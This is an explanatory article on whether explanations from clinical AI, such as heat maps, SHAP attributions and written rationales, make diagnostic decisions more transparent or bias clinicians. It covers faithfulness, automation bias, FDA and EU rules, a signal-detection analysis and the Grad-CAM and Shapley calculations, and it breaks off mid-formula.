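# Explanations in Clinical AI: Do They Make Decisions More Transparent or More Biased?

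## What an explanation is in clinical AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is a group of methods for explaining to people why an AI model gave a particular output. In medicine, the output is usually a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested treatment, and the explanation appears next to it on the clinician's screen. The explanation may be a coloured overlay on a scan, a list of the blood results that raised a risk score, or a few sentences of reasoning. Supporters expect explanations to help clinicians see how a model works and catch its mistakes. Critics argue that explanations often misdescribe the model and make clinicians more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

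A simple example is the chest X-ray model described in *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). It is a neural network, meaning that it gets its numerical settings from training on examples instead of from hand-written rules. It takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia and a heat map, also called a saliency map, which marks the image regions that a method scores as important to the prediction. On 420 test images, the network scored 0.435 on a measure that combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. The model is old, but researchers still publish chest X-ray models with the same kind of heat map.

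Suppose a doctor opens such a result and sees a high probability of pneumonia and a red patch over the lower left lung. If the method scored the regions correctly, the patch shows her roughly where in the image the evidence was, which she could not learn from the probability alone. If the patch had covered the patient's shoulder, she would have had a reason to distrust the probability.

She still does not know which feature of that region mattered. One of the sample images in *CheXNet* comes from a patient with a collapsed lung who already had a chest tube, and the radiologist's caption says the model detected the abnormal lung. That may be right, but doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, and Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a network trained on the same public images could learn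 to detect the tube. A coarse patch of colour over that side of the chest would be consistent with detecting either the lung or the tube.

The heat map also can't establish whether the patient has pneumonia. As Zech and colleagues note, the diagnosis requires suggestive clinical features as well as a positive X-ray, and neither the network nor the radiologists in the comparison saw any patient history. The doctor has to combine the X-ray findings with the clinical features herself.

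Software of this kind is a form of clinical decision support, which the US government's eCQI Resource Center page *Clinical decision support (CDS)* defines as health information technology that helps care teams make better decisions. The category includes tools that don't use machine learning, such as plain alerts and reminders. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces it to rule-based systems of the late 1950s. In the modern version, a model makes a recommendation from data in the patient's electronic record, and the clinician sees it on a screen, sometimes with an explanation. Because the clinician makes the decision, an explanation can help or harm the patient only by changing what the clinician does with the advice.

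### Readable models and explained models

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for people to read its workings directly. For example, a short scoring rule might add up points for age, breathing rate and confusion, and anyone who sees the points can tell why the total is high. *Unveiling the Algorithm* (2025) points out that even a perfectly transparent model can be biased or poorly validated, in which case it deserves no trust.

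Nobody can read a large neural network in this way. The copy of the *CheXNet* model that Zech and colleagues built had 6,963,081 numerical settings. For such a "black box", developers use a separate procedure to produce a post hoc explanation after the model has been trained. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) describe a common method in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, in which a second, simpler model learns to imitate the black box's outputs and the clinician sees this simpler model as the explanation. The black box still makes the prediction. They observe that the imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect one would be no different from the original. Other post hoc methods, including the one behind the pneumonia heat map, compute their scores from values inside the network.

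*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026) reports that writers disagree on vocabulary and that many use "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. More important than the terms is whether the explanation is the model's own calculation, as in an interpretable model, or a separate, post hoc account that may not match it. Researchers have mostly shown clinicians post hoc explanations, which Gambetti and colleagues found in over 80% of the 31 evaluations they surveyed.

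Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a patient's risk came out at 30%, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a whole set of patients. The same method can often supply both. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, describe a model built on data from 1,062 patients that predicts whether the bowel will stall after bladder removal. Its developers published both an overall ranking of the important factors and breakdowns for single patients. A sensible overall ranking does not guarantee that the breakdown for a particular patient is sensible.

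### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the dispute over explanations in clinical AI depends on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how right it looks to its reader. The distinction in this form comes largely from research on language software, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a system with an added component, trained on human-written reasons, that generates reasons for the model's decision. The component learns to produce the sort of thing people say, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's own processing.

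An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful. Suppose a pneumonia model relies on a marking in the corner of the image. A heat map that highlights the corner is faithful, and because it looks absurd, it alerts the doctor to the fault. If the map highlighted the lower lung instead, it would look plausible but hide the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, at least where it has legal consequences. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility as being convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct, so a highly plausible explanation of a wrong diagnosis makes that diagnosis more convincing.

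Of the two, plausibility is much easier to measure, because researchers can simply ask people. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), which presents another chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 of the model's heat maps. They gave the maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5 and noted attention to visible artefacts in 9% of them. These results don't show whether the highlighted regions drove the predictions. All 100 maps also came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review could not show what the maps look like when the model is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs them.

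### The main families

Explanations for images are usually heat maps. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for producing them, overlays the scan with blurred colour. LIME, which works on many kinds of data, can instead grey out the regions that mattered less to the prediction.

When a model's input is a table of measurements, the explanation is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The best-known method is SHAP. For a sepsis score, it might give +0.12 for a high lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) and −0.03 for a normal temperature. These numbers describe the model, and Stan and colleagues caution that they do not identify a cause of the illness or a treatment that would work. A large attribution for lactate is therefore not evidence that lowering lactate would help.

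An example-based explanation shows similar past cases or typical examples, such as three earlier X-rays that the system treats as close to the current one, with their diagnoses. A concept-based explanation uses terms that clinicians already know, such as "irregular border" and "several colours" for a skin lesion, where a heat map would only mark an area of the image. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have put a patient in the low-risk group if her creatinine (a measure of kidney function) had been normal.

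Language models have added another kind of explanation, the written rationale, which gives reasons for a diagnosis or recommendation in prose. It reads like a colleague's note and can draw on knowledge from across medicine. It also shows the problem of faithfulness most clearly, because a fluent rationale may be a sound argument for the model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that makes this distinction. A sound argument is still useful, since the doctor can check it against the patient.

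### Two meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has two meanings in this debate. Model bias is a systematic error in the model, such as one that affects a particular group of patients. Clinician bias is a fault in how the clinician weighs evidence. Explanations are supposed to expose model bias, but critics fear that they worsen clinician bias.

Zech and colleagues found a clear example of model bias when they rebuilt the *CheXNet* model using 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so the hospital alone strongly predicted the label. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image alone was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites.

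To test whether a pneumonia model would exploit this, they built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. With equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which was not in the training data. With nearly all the pneumonia at Mount Sinai, the model learned to recognize the hospital along with the disease, and its score rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

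Heat maps showed that the hospital-naming network responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the token was only the most visible sign of the hospital. The method divides an image into 49 squares, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with near certainty. The researchers needed an extra calculation to make the token stand out. They also had to look through the images themselves to discover another difference, X-rays from the emergency department stored with black and white reversed. They call heat maps "inexact". An explanation can therefore provide useful evidence of model bias and still miss much of it.

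Bias in the clinician's judgement takes several forms. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to let the first figure or diagnosis one sees influence later conclusions. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and discount the rest. A red patch on an X-ray could plausibly trigger all three, because it comes from a machine, marks a spot before the doctor has looked for herself, and can lead her to expect a finding there. Babic and colleagues add that people tend to turn explanations into misleading stories, and that a deceptively simple rationale can make them overconfident.

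The two kinds of bias can vary independently. The same heat map might show a developer that a model is faulty and later lead a doctor to accept that model's error.

### Relying on advice

Researchers call it over-reliance when a doctor accepts wrong advice from a model, and under-reliance when a doctor rejects right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* (2022) notes that an unexplained model can lead to both problems, because some clinicians distrust a black box and ignore it, while others trust it too much.

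Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays and gets 85 right. A doctor who accepts every answer never under-relies on the model, but she over-relies on it 15 times. If an explanation leads a more cautious doctor to accept more of the answers, whether his patients benefit depends on whether those additional answers are correct. An increase in trust or in agreement with the model is easy to measure, but it is not a good result in itself.

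Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated doctor is 80% sure in each of fifty cases, she will be right in about forty. An explanation can raise her confidence to 95% without making her more accurate, and she may then skip a follow-up test that would have caught an error.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

A developer looking for faults has thousands of images, knows the right answers for many of them, and can treat each explanation as a hypothesis to check. Even Babic and colleagues, who oppose making post hoc explanations a legal requirement, accept that approximations of a black box can help researchers improve a system.

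Regulators want grounds for deciding whether a product can be sold and under what conditions it can be used. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its approach in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses medical images, such as a pneumonia detector, remains a regulated device. Other decision-support software can be exempt from device regulation if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. To make this review possible, the FDA mostly recommends providing information about the whole product: the data used to develop it, a plain-language description of how the method works, and its results in clinical studies. It also recommends providing relevant information about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted input data. The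 agency does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time.

Patients have a different interest. Someone facing surgery may want to know why her doctor thinks it is right for her, and a list of pixel scores doesn't tell her that. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests at all.

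The dispute is mainly about explanations for a clinician treating an individual patient. Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, observe that AI experts tend to value being able to trace what a model did, while clinicians want help with the decision and protection for the patient. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, see current methods causing problems in decisions about individual patients. A developer who suspects that a heat map is misleading can compare it with thousands of others, but a doctor with one X-ray and one heat map usually can't find out before treating the patient whether the highlighted area is what the model used.

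## The arguments on each side and what they predict

Defenders of XAI largely accept that a doctor with one X-ray and one heat map can't check the map, but they still think explanations are worth having. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer seven criticisms of XAI. They concede that explanations can be wrong, that users misread them, and that no explanation can replace a proper test of the model. Their main claim is that explanations help keep clinicians in control. Hospitals could adopt AI quickly and on a large scale, models can fail in unforeseen ways, and clinicians who can't engage with a model's reasons may end up merely carrying out its recommendations.

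In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) compared the arguments and rebuttals in 34 publications from six years of debate and found neither a consensus nor a trend. They conclude that clinical AI does not have to be explainable as long as a human makes the decision. This leaves open whether explanations help, since they could be useful without being necessary.

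The two sides are closer on regulation than their papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations a strict requirement. Cinà and colleagues also doubt that the field is mature enough for one, and would let developers choose a technique and ask them to justify the choice. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an explanation helps a clinician treat an individual patient.

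### Catching the model's mistakes

The most direct argument for explanations is that they let a clinician overrule the model when its reason is bad. The standard example is a model that treated asthma as lowering the risk for patients with pneumonia. Hospitals had given pneumonia patients with asthma more intensive care, so they did well, and the model linked asthma to good outcomes without accounting for the care. A doctor who saw that asthma had lowered her patient's risk score would know something was wrong.

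The philosopher Alex John London, a leading critic of explainability requirements, disputes the example in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote. He argues that the model may have been right about the risk of death under usual care, because usual care for asthmatic patients included intensive care, and that with better data on treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This is a fair defence of the model's accuracy, but using its score to decide who needs intensive care would still have been a bad mistake. A doctor would be more likely to notice that mistake if she could see that asthma had lowered the patient's predicted risk.

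The example works because "asthma" means the same thing to the doctor as it does in the data. Cinà and colleagues think this is why explanations are more promising for health records than for scans. If a method picks out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician can consider whether those are sensible reasons. The defence is weaker for images because a single pixel has no meaning of its own and, as with the chest tube, a highlighted region doesn't show what the model recognised there.

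Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients, and call the expectation a "false hope". As Cinà and colleagues restate the problem, users often can't decide whether an explanation makes sense for a single case, so they fall back on unsupported intuition. The glucose example only partly avoids this problem, because a model could give glucose too much weight due to a quirk in one hospital's records, and "high glucose raised the risk" would still sound right.

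Babic and colleagues call what a reader gains from a post hoc explanation "ersatz understanding". The doctor thinks she understands the model better, but she has only read a second model's imitation of it. She might have been safer without the explanation, because she would have known that she didn't understand the model.

Defenders have two replies to this. The first is that all science simplifies, a point Blackman and Veerapen report and accept. The ideal gas law leaves out a great deal about real gases and still explains how they behave, so an explanation isn't worthless just because it is simpler than the model. That seems right, but physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, while a doctor usually can't tell when an explanation doesn't match the model.

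The other reply is that people can learn to use imperfect tools. Cinà and colleagues point out that many researchers misuse p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and argue that this is no reason to abandon significance testing. They recommend training users and designing better interfaces. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because many researchers misuse p-values despite being trained in statistics.

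### Answering for a decision

Supporters also argue that it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for a decision while denying her the means to judge the advice behind it. If she follows unexplained advice and the patient is harmed, she can't show that the advice was reasonable, and if she wrongly rejects it, she had no stated reasoning to argue against. Some of the writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review fear that doctors would practice defensive medicine by following the machine mainly to avoid blame.

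Babic and colleagues argue that accountability is a good reason to want interpretable models but a poor reason to want post hoc explanations. After a mistake, investigators can retrace the steps of an interpretable model, whereas a post hoc explanation only approximates the calculation behind it and can mislead them. Modern products also chain several models together, so an investigator would have to combine a partial explanation of each. Another writer in the review adds that a court's experts would probably want the training data, the validation results and the regulatory file, which an explanation of a single output doesn't provide.

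Blackman and Veerapen add that good decisions sometimes have bad outcomes, so a doctor's liability depends on whether she reached her decision reasonably. They compare black-box advice to clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know about the patient. Blackman and Veerapen reject the more popular comparison with MRI scanners because radiologists understand the physics behind the scans.

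The comparison with guidelines is also imperfect, because a guideline committee usually publishes its reasons, even when they amount to opinion, and a doctor can decide that those reasons don't apply to her patient. With a black-box model, she may know only how often it is right and on what kinds of patients. That could justify consulting the model, but it does little to help her decide whether her current patient is an exception.

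### What patients need to know

Some writers argue that patients can't consent to treatment without adequate information, so the doctor must be able to explain how the AI reached its result. Opponents answer that consent has only ever required doctors to explain risks and benefits, not mechanisms. Blackman and Veerapen extend the point to diagnosis. Doctors often diagnose a condition by ruling out the alternatives, or call it idiopathic, meaning that nobody knows its cause. By some estimates, as many as two in three patients have a symptom that doctors never explain in biomedical terms. Blackman and Veerapen found nothing in the literature they reviewed that treats this as an obstacle to consent, and they suspect a double standard for AI.

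They also pose a dilemma about treatment advice. Either the doctor has other knowledge to base her plan on and can give the patient her own reasons, or she has none and couldn't judge the AI's explanation anyway. But most difficult cases fall somewhere in between. An explanation should help most when a doctor knows enough to recognise a bad reason for a treatment but not enough to choose the treatment confidently on her own, as may happen in these cases.

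Ploug and Holm approach consent through the questions a patient might ask, such as which alternatives the doctor considered, why she followed the AI's advice, or why a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis. Doctors compare possible diagnoses and choose the one that best accounts for the findings, so they can explain why they chose it over the others. Most AI systems make no such comparison, and their explanations usually list the inputs that mattered. The patient also hears an explanation that has been simplified twice, first by the explanation method and then by the doctor. On this evidence, consent gives patients a strong claim to the doctor's reasons and the model's track record, but only a weak claim to a heat map.

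### Trust and the comparison with drugs

An accurate model does nothing for patients if doctors ignore it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) defend understandable systems on this basis in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. People often reject an algorithm's output even after watching it perform well, which researchers call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the algorithm's field and people who find the system opaque. Clinicians might therefore benefit more from a less accurate model that they understand than from a better one that they refuse to use. Hatherley and colleagues argue that developers have to take this preference into account even if it is a prejudice.

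Critics worry that people will trust a model more than its accuracy justifies. Marzyeh Ghassemi argued in a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, that people over-trust AI when they believe it can do something they can't and when they expect it to reduce a risk. Both situations are common in emergency and intensive care. She would tell doctors when the model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like the one they are treating, and give explanations only to the people who audit it.

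London would instead have doctors trust AI the way they trust drugs. Hatherley and colleagues quote his examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which they have used to stabilise mood for half a century although why it works remains uncertain. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether the doctor can explain why. London concludes that, without evidence of offsetting benefits, a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Ghassemi and colleagues likewise recommend rigorously testing models on data they have not seen, both where they were developed and elsewhere. Babic and colleagues want clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices, with the intended users operating the model. They note that many physicians know little about the trials behind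 a drug, but reasonably prescribe it because the FDA approved it and other experts have examined it.

There are several objections to the analogy between AI and pills. Cinà and colleagues argue that AI is more like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control.

A more serious difference is in how well results apply elsewhere. Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a drug's effect in a trial carries over to other hospitals much better than a model's accuracy does. A model's performance can drop when a hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats a different mix of patients. Blackman and Veerapen quote an example from Thailand, where a model for diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting in a hospital made many of the images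 impossible for it to grade. Doctors can therefore usually rely on a drug's trial results, but may not be able to rely on a model's test results from another city.

Explanations wouldn't necessarily protect the clinician. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can compare her patient with the people in the training data if developers publish that information, and that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. The pneumonia models that learned to recognise the hospital are evidence for their view. Testing on X-rays from Indiana exposed that fault, while heat maps showed only part of what distinguished the hospitals. Grote thinks opacity makes such problems harder to find, but he also says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new patients.

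Cinà and colleagues argue that we don't have to choose between validation and explanation, and they want both. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help developers discard implausible models before starting one. This is a good reason to give explanations to developers, which the critics already accept, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to show them to clinicians.

Hatherley and colleagues point out that high accuracy on a test set doesn't establish that patients do better, because a doctor has to interpret the output and act on it first. They apply London's phrase to the opposite view, saying that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes could also be a lethal prejudice. The trials with real users that Babic and colleagues want would meet the objection about test accuracy.

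### Models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than black boxes with or without explanations attached. She would accept a black box only after developers had shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. Clinicians can read an interpretable model directly, so they don't have to ask whether a separate explanation matches it.

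Most people in the dispute find interpretable models attractive where they are possible. Cinà and colleagues advise using a simple, readable model whenever one will do. They cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score. Babic and colleagues exempt interpretable models from their main criticism and would accept some loss of accuracy to use them in decisions about fairness. For example, if a hospital uses predictions of kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, everyone affected should be able to know the rule in advance.

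The objection is that readable models are less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen offer what they regard as a mathematical proof. The algorithms that people can understand are a subset of all the algorithms that could do a task, so the best one in that subset can't beat the best one overall. They conclude that requiring explainability either lowers performance or leaves it unchanged.

The proof is valid but shows less than Hatherley and colleagues suggest. It compares the best algorithms that could exist, but a development team never searches them all, and it has limited time, limited data and errors in its records. Rudin's claim, as their paper quotes it, is that in practice methods often differ little in performance, and that developers who can read their results can find problems in the data and build a better model on the next attempt. Under those conditions, insisting on a readable model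 could lead a team to a more accurate one. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task.

Whether an interpretable model can be accurate enough probably depends most on the kind of data. Rudin's case for such models is strongest for structured records, where each input already has a meaning. Babic and colleagues think that images and genetic sequences need more complex models, and that limiting the complexity could reduce accuracy. Grote doubts that "strong" interpretability, where the whole model is simple, is feasible in much of medicine. For images, he suggests a compromise called "moderate" interpretability, where a deep network includes parts that people can interpret. His example is a network for mammograms that builds in the way radiologists reason from earlier cases. Clinicians can inspect that part, although the rest of the network remains difficult to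 interpret.

### What the law asks

In the United States, the test of whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the statute, the review is meant to keep her from relying primarily on the software's recommendations when she diagnoses or treats a patient. The wording reflects the theory that professionals who can see the basis for advice will rely on the advice less, whereas critics expect them to rely on the advice more.

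The FDA issued new guidance on this test on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with the current version, dated January 29. The guidance supersedes a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The statute has not changed. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, under the new guidance, the agency won't enforce device rules against some software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. The National Law Review notes that the agency will now consider how automated the software is, as well as how urgent the decision is, when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

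The agency mostly recommends information about the product as a whole, so a developer can meet much of the test without explaining any individual prediction. Blackman and Veerapen favour this kind of transparency. The test doesn't apply to most of the heat maps in this debate, because image-analysis software remains a regulated device.

European law comes closer to setting a requirement for each output. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and Ploug and Holm take "high-risk" to include most or all AI in health care. Article 13 does not specify what interpreting an output involves. It might mean seeing why the model gave a patient a 30% risk, or only knowing what the 30% refers to and how often such estimates are right.

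Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it, and the article mentions the need to stay aware of automation bias. An explanation that made doctors more likely to accept errors would therefore be a poor way to comply.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

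Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives rights to the patient. It entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. But it covers only the listed uses, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public health services. A diagnostic device normally counts as high-risk because it is a regulated product, not because its use is listed, so a patient whose X-ray a model misread probably couldn't rely on Article 86. Even if she could, a doctor could give the required explanation without a heat map.

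### Two predictions

Most of these arguments depend on what clinicians do when they see an explanation. If explanations make the model more transparent, clinicians should reject more of its wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice. If explanations mainly persuade, clinicians should accept more of its advice, right or wrong.

An invented example shows why overall accuracy can't distinguish the two. Suppose every case has two possible diagnoses, so a clinician who rejects a wrong answer from the AI always chooses the right one. The AI is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, clinicians are correct in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, so they are correct in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of all cases.

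Two kinds of explanation could change these results in different ways. With explanation X, clinicians are still correct in 90% of the cases where the AI is right, and they improve from 50% to 60% where it is wrong. With explanation Y, they improve from 90% to 95% where the AI is right but drop from 50% to 40% where it is wrong. Overall accuracy is 84% with either explanation, so a study that reported only that figure would show no difference between them.

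Explanations X and Y help different patients. In 1,000 cases, the AI gives wrong advice 200 times. Clinicians follow 100 of those errors without an explanation, 80 with X and 120 with Y. Y makes up for the extra errors because clinicians reject only 40 pieces of good advice instead of 80. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the diseases involved, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan.

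X and Y are also no longer tied if the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose a hospital uses the same software on a group of patients for whom it is right only 60% of the time, and clinicians respond to right and wrong advice as before. They are now correct in 74% of cases without an explanation, 78% with X and 73% with Y. Explanation Y used to improve clinicians' accuracy and now slightly reduces it, only because the AI is right less often.

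Signal-detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people separate real signals from noise, gives a separate number to each effect. Let H be the share of right advice that clinicians accept, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(40%) is −0.25. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

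c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first measure, d′, is how well clinicians separate right advice from wrong. It is 0 if they accept both equally often, and grows as the two rates move apart. The second, c, measures their general leaning, and is more negative the more they lean towards accepting advice. Without an explanation, H is 90% and F is 50%, so d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and c is −1.28/2 = −0.64.

| | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | Correct overall, AI right in 80% | Correct overall, AI right in 60% | d′ | c |
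|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 50% | 82% | 74% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Explanation X | 90% | 40% | 84% | 78% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Explanation Y | 95% | 60% | 84% | 73% | 1.39 | −0.95 |

Explanation X fits the transparency account. The separation between right and wrong advice rises clearly, and clinicians become slightly less inclined to accept advice in general. Explanation Y works mostly by persuasion, making clinicians much more inclined to accept advice while improving separation only a little. If it had persuaded them without improving separation at all, d′ would have stayed at 1.28, and clinicians who accepted 95% of the right advice would also have accepted about 64% of the wrong advice.

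Persuasion can be good for patients. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, explanation Y gains 0.05p from the good advice clinicians now accept and loses 0.10(1 − p) from the errors they now follow. The gain is larger than the loss when the AI is right in more than two-thirds of cases. Above 80%, Y also beats X, and at 90% the totals are 89.5% for Y and 87% for X. Hatherley and colleagues' point about doctors who refuse good advice is therefore a good one when the model is very accurate. But the benefit depends on the model staying accurate, and Grote's examples give reason to doubt that it will do so everywhere.

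Both accounts are consistent with clinicians accepting correct advice more often when the AI explains it, but only the persuasion account predicts that they will also accept wrong advice more often. A study can therefore support either account only if it reports acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice separately.

Several narrower claims also lead to predictions. If Cinà and colleagues are right about meaningful inputs, d′ should rise more when an explanation lists blood results than when it highlights areas of a scan. If Rudin is right, d′ should rise more with an interpretable model than with a post hoc explanation of an equally accurate black box. Telling doctors when the model is likely to be wrong, as Ghassemi proposes, should also raise d′, even without explanations of individual predictions. If explanations produce ersatz understanding, clinicians should become more confident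 while d′ does not change.

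## How explanations are computed and whether they match the model

The transparency account assumes that explanations give clinicians accurate information about the model. Researchers can test this without clinicians by altering a model or its input and seeing what happens to the explanation. The results depend heavily on the explanation method, so this section describes what each method calculates.

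### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a heat map method for convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors over an image. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. One detector might respond to hazy texture and another to the edge of a rib, although nobody assigns these patterns and many have no simple name.

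To explain a pneumonia score, the software first calculates gradients, meaning how much the score would change if the number in a given cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over all the cells of a feature map to get one weight for that map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Here y is the pneumonia score before the network turns it into a probability, A^k_ij is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. A positive weight means that more of this pattern would raise the score. The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

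L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose the haze map has a weight of 0.5 and the rib map a weight of −0.3. A cell in the lower left lung with a haze value of 4 and a rib value of 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and turns red. A cell near the shoulder with no haze and a rib value of 3 gets −0.9, which becomes 0, so it stays uncoloured.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they wanted to show only what supported the answer, and because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the right object. As a result, a doctor can't tell from the map whether an area counted against pneumonia or made no difference.

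The result is coarse because the last feature maps are small. They were 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and 7 by 7 in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia maps. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each square of the 7 by 7 grid is 5 cm across, while a lung nodule is at most 3 cm. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and blends the colours, so the patch can look more precise than the calculation behind it. Earlier layers have finer grids, but maps made from them are worse at separating one answer from another.

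Other methods trace gradients back to individual pixels. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values along the way and produces a crisp, detailed picture, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM patch. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the Guided Backpropagation pictures for "dog" and "cat" were very similar for a photograph of both animals, which was already a reason to be suspicious of the method.

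### Shapley values

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and a baseline.

Consider an invented risk model with two inputs, where the baseline is a patient with neither risk factor:

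| High lactate | Old age | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |

A patient with both factors has a predicted risk of 50%, which is 40 points above the baseline. If we add high lactate first, the risk rises from 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 points. If we add it after old age, the risk rises from 20% to 50%, a gain of 30. The Shapley value for lactate is the average of these gains, 25 points. Old age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15, and the two values add up to the 40-point rise.

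The two factors would add only 30 points if each had the same effect with or without the other. The other 10 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits them evenly. A doctor who reads "lactate +25, age +15" can't tell that the factors interact, or that the prediction would fall by 30 points, not 25, if the lactate were normal and the age unchanged. As with any feature attribution, the numbers describe the model, not the cause of the illness.

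With more inputs, the software averages over every order in which they could be added, using the formula

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

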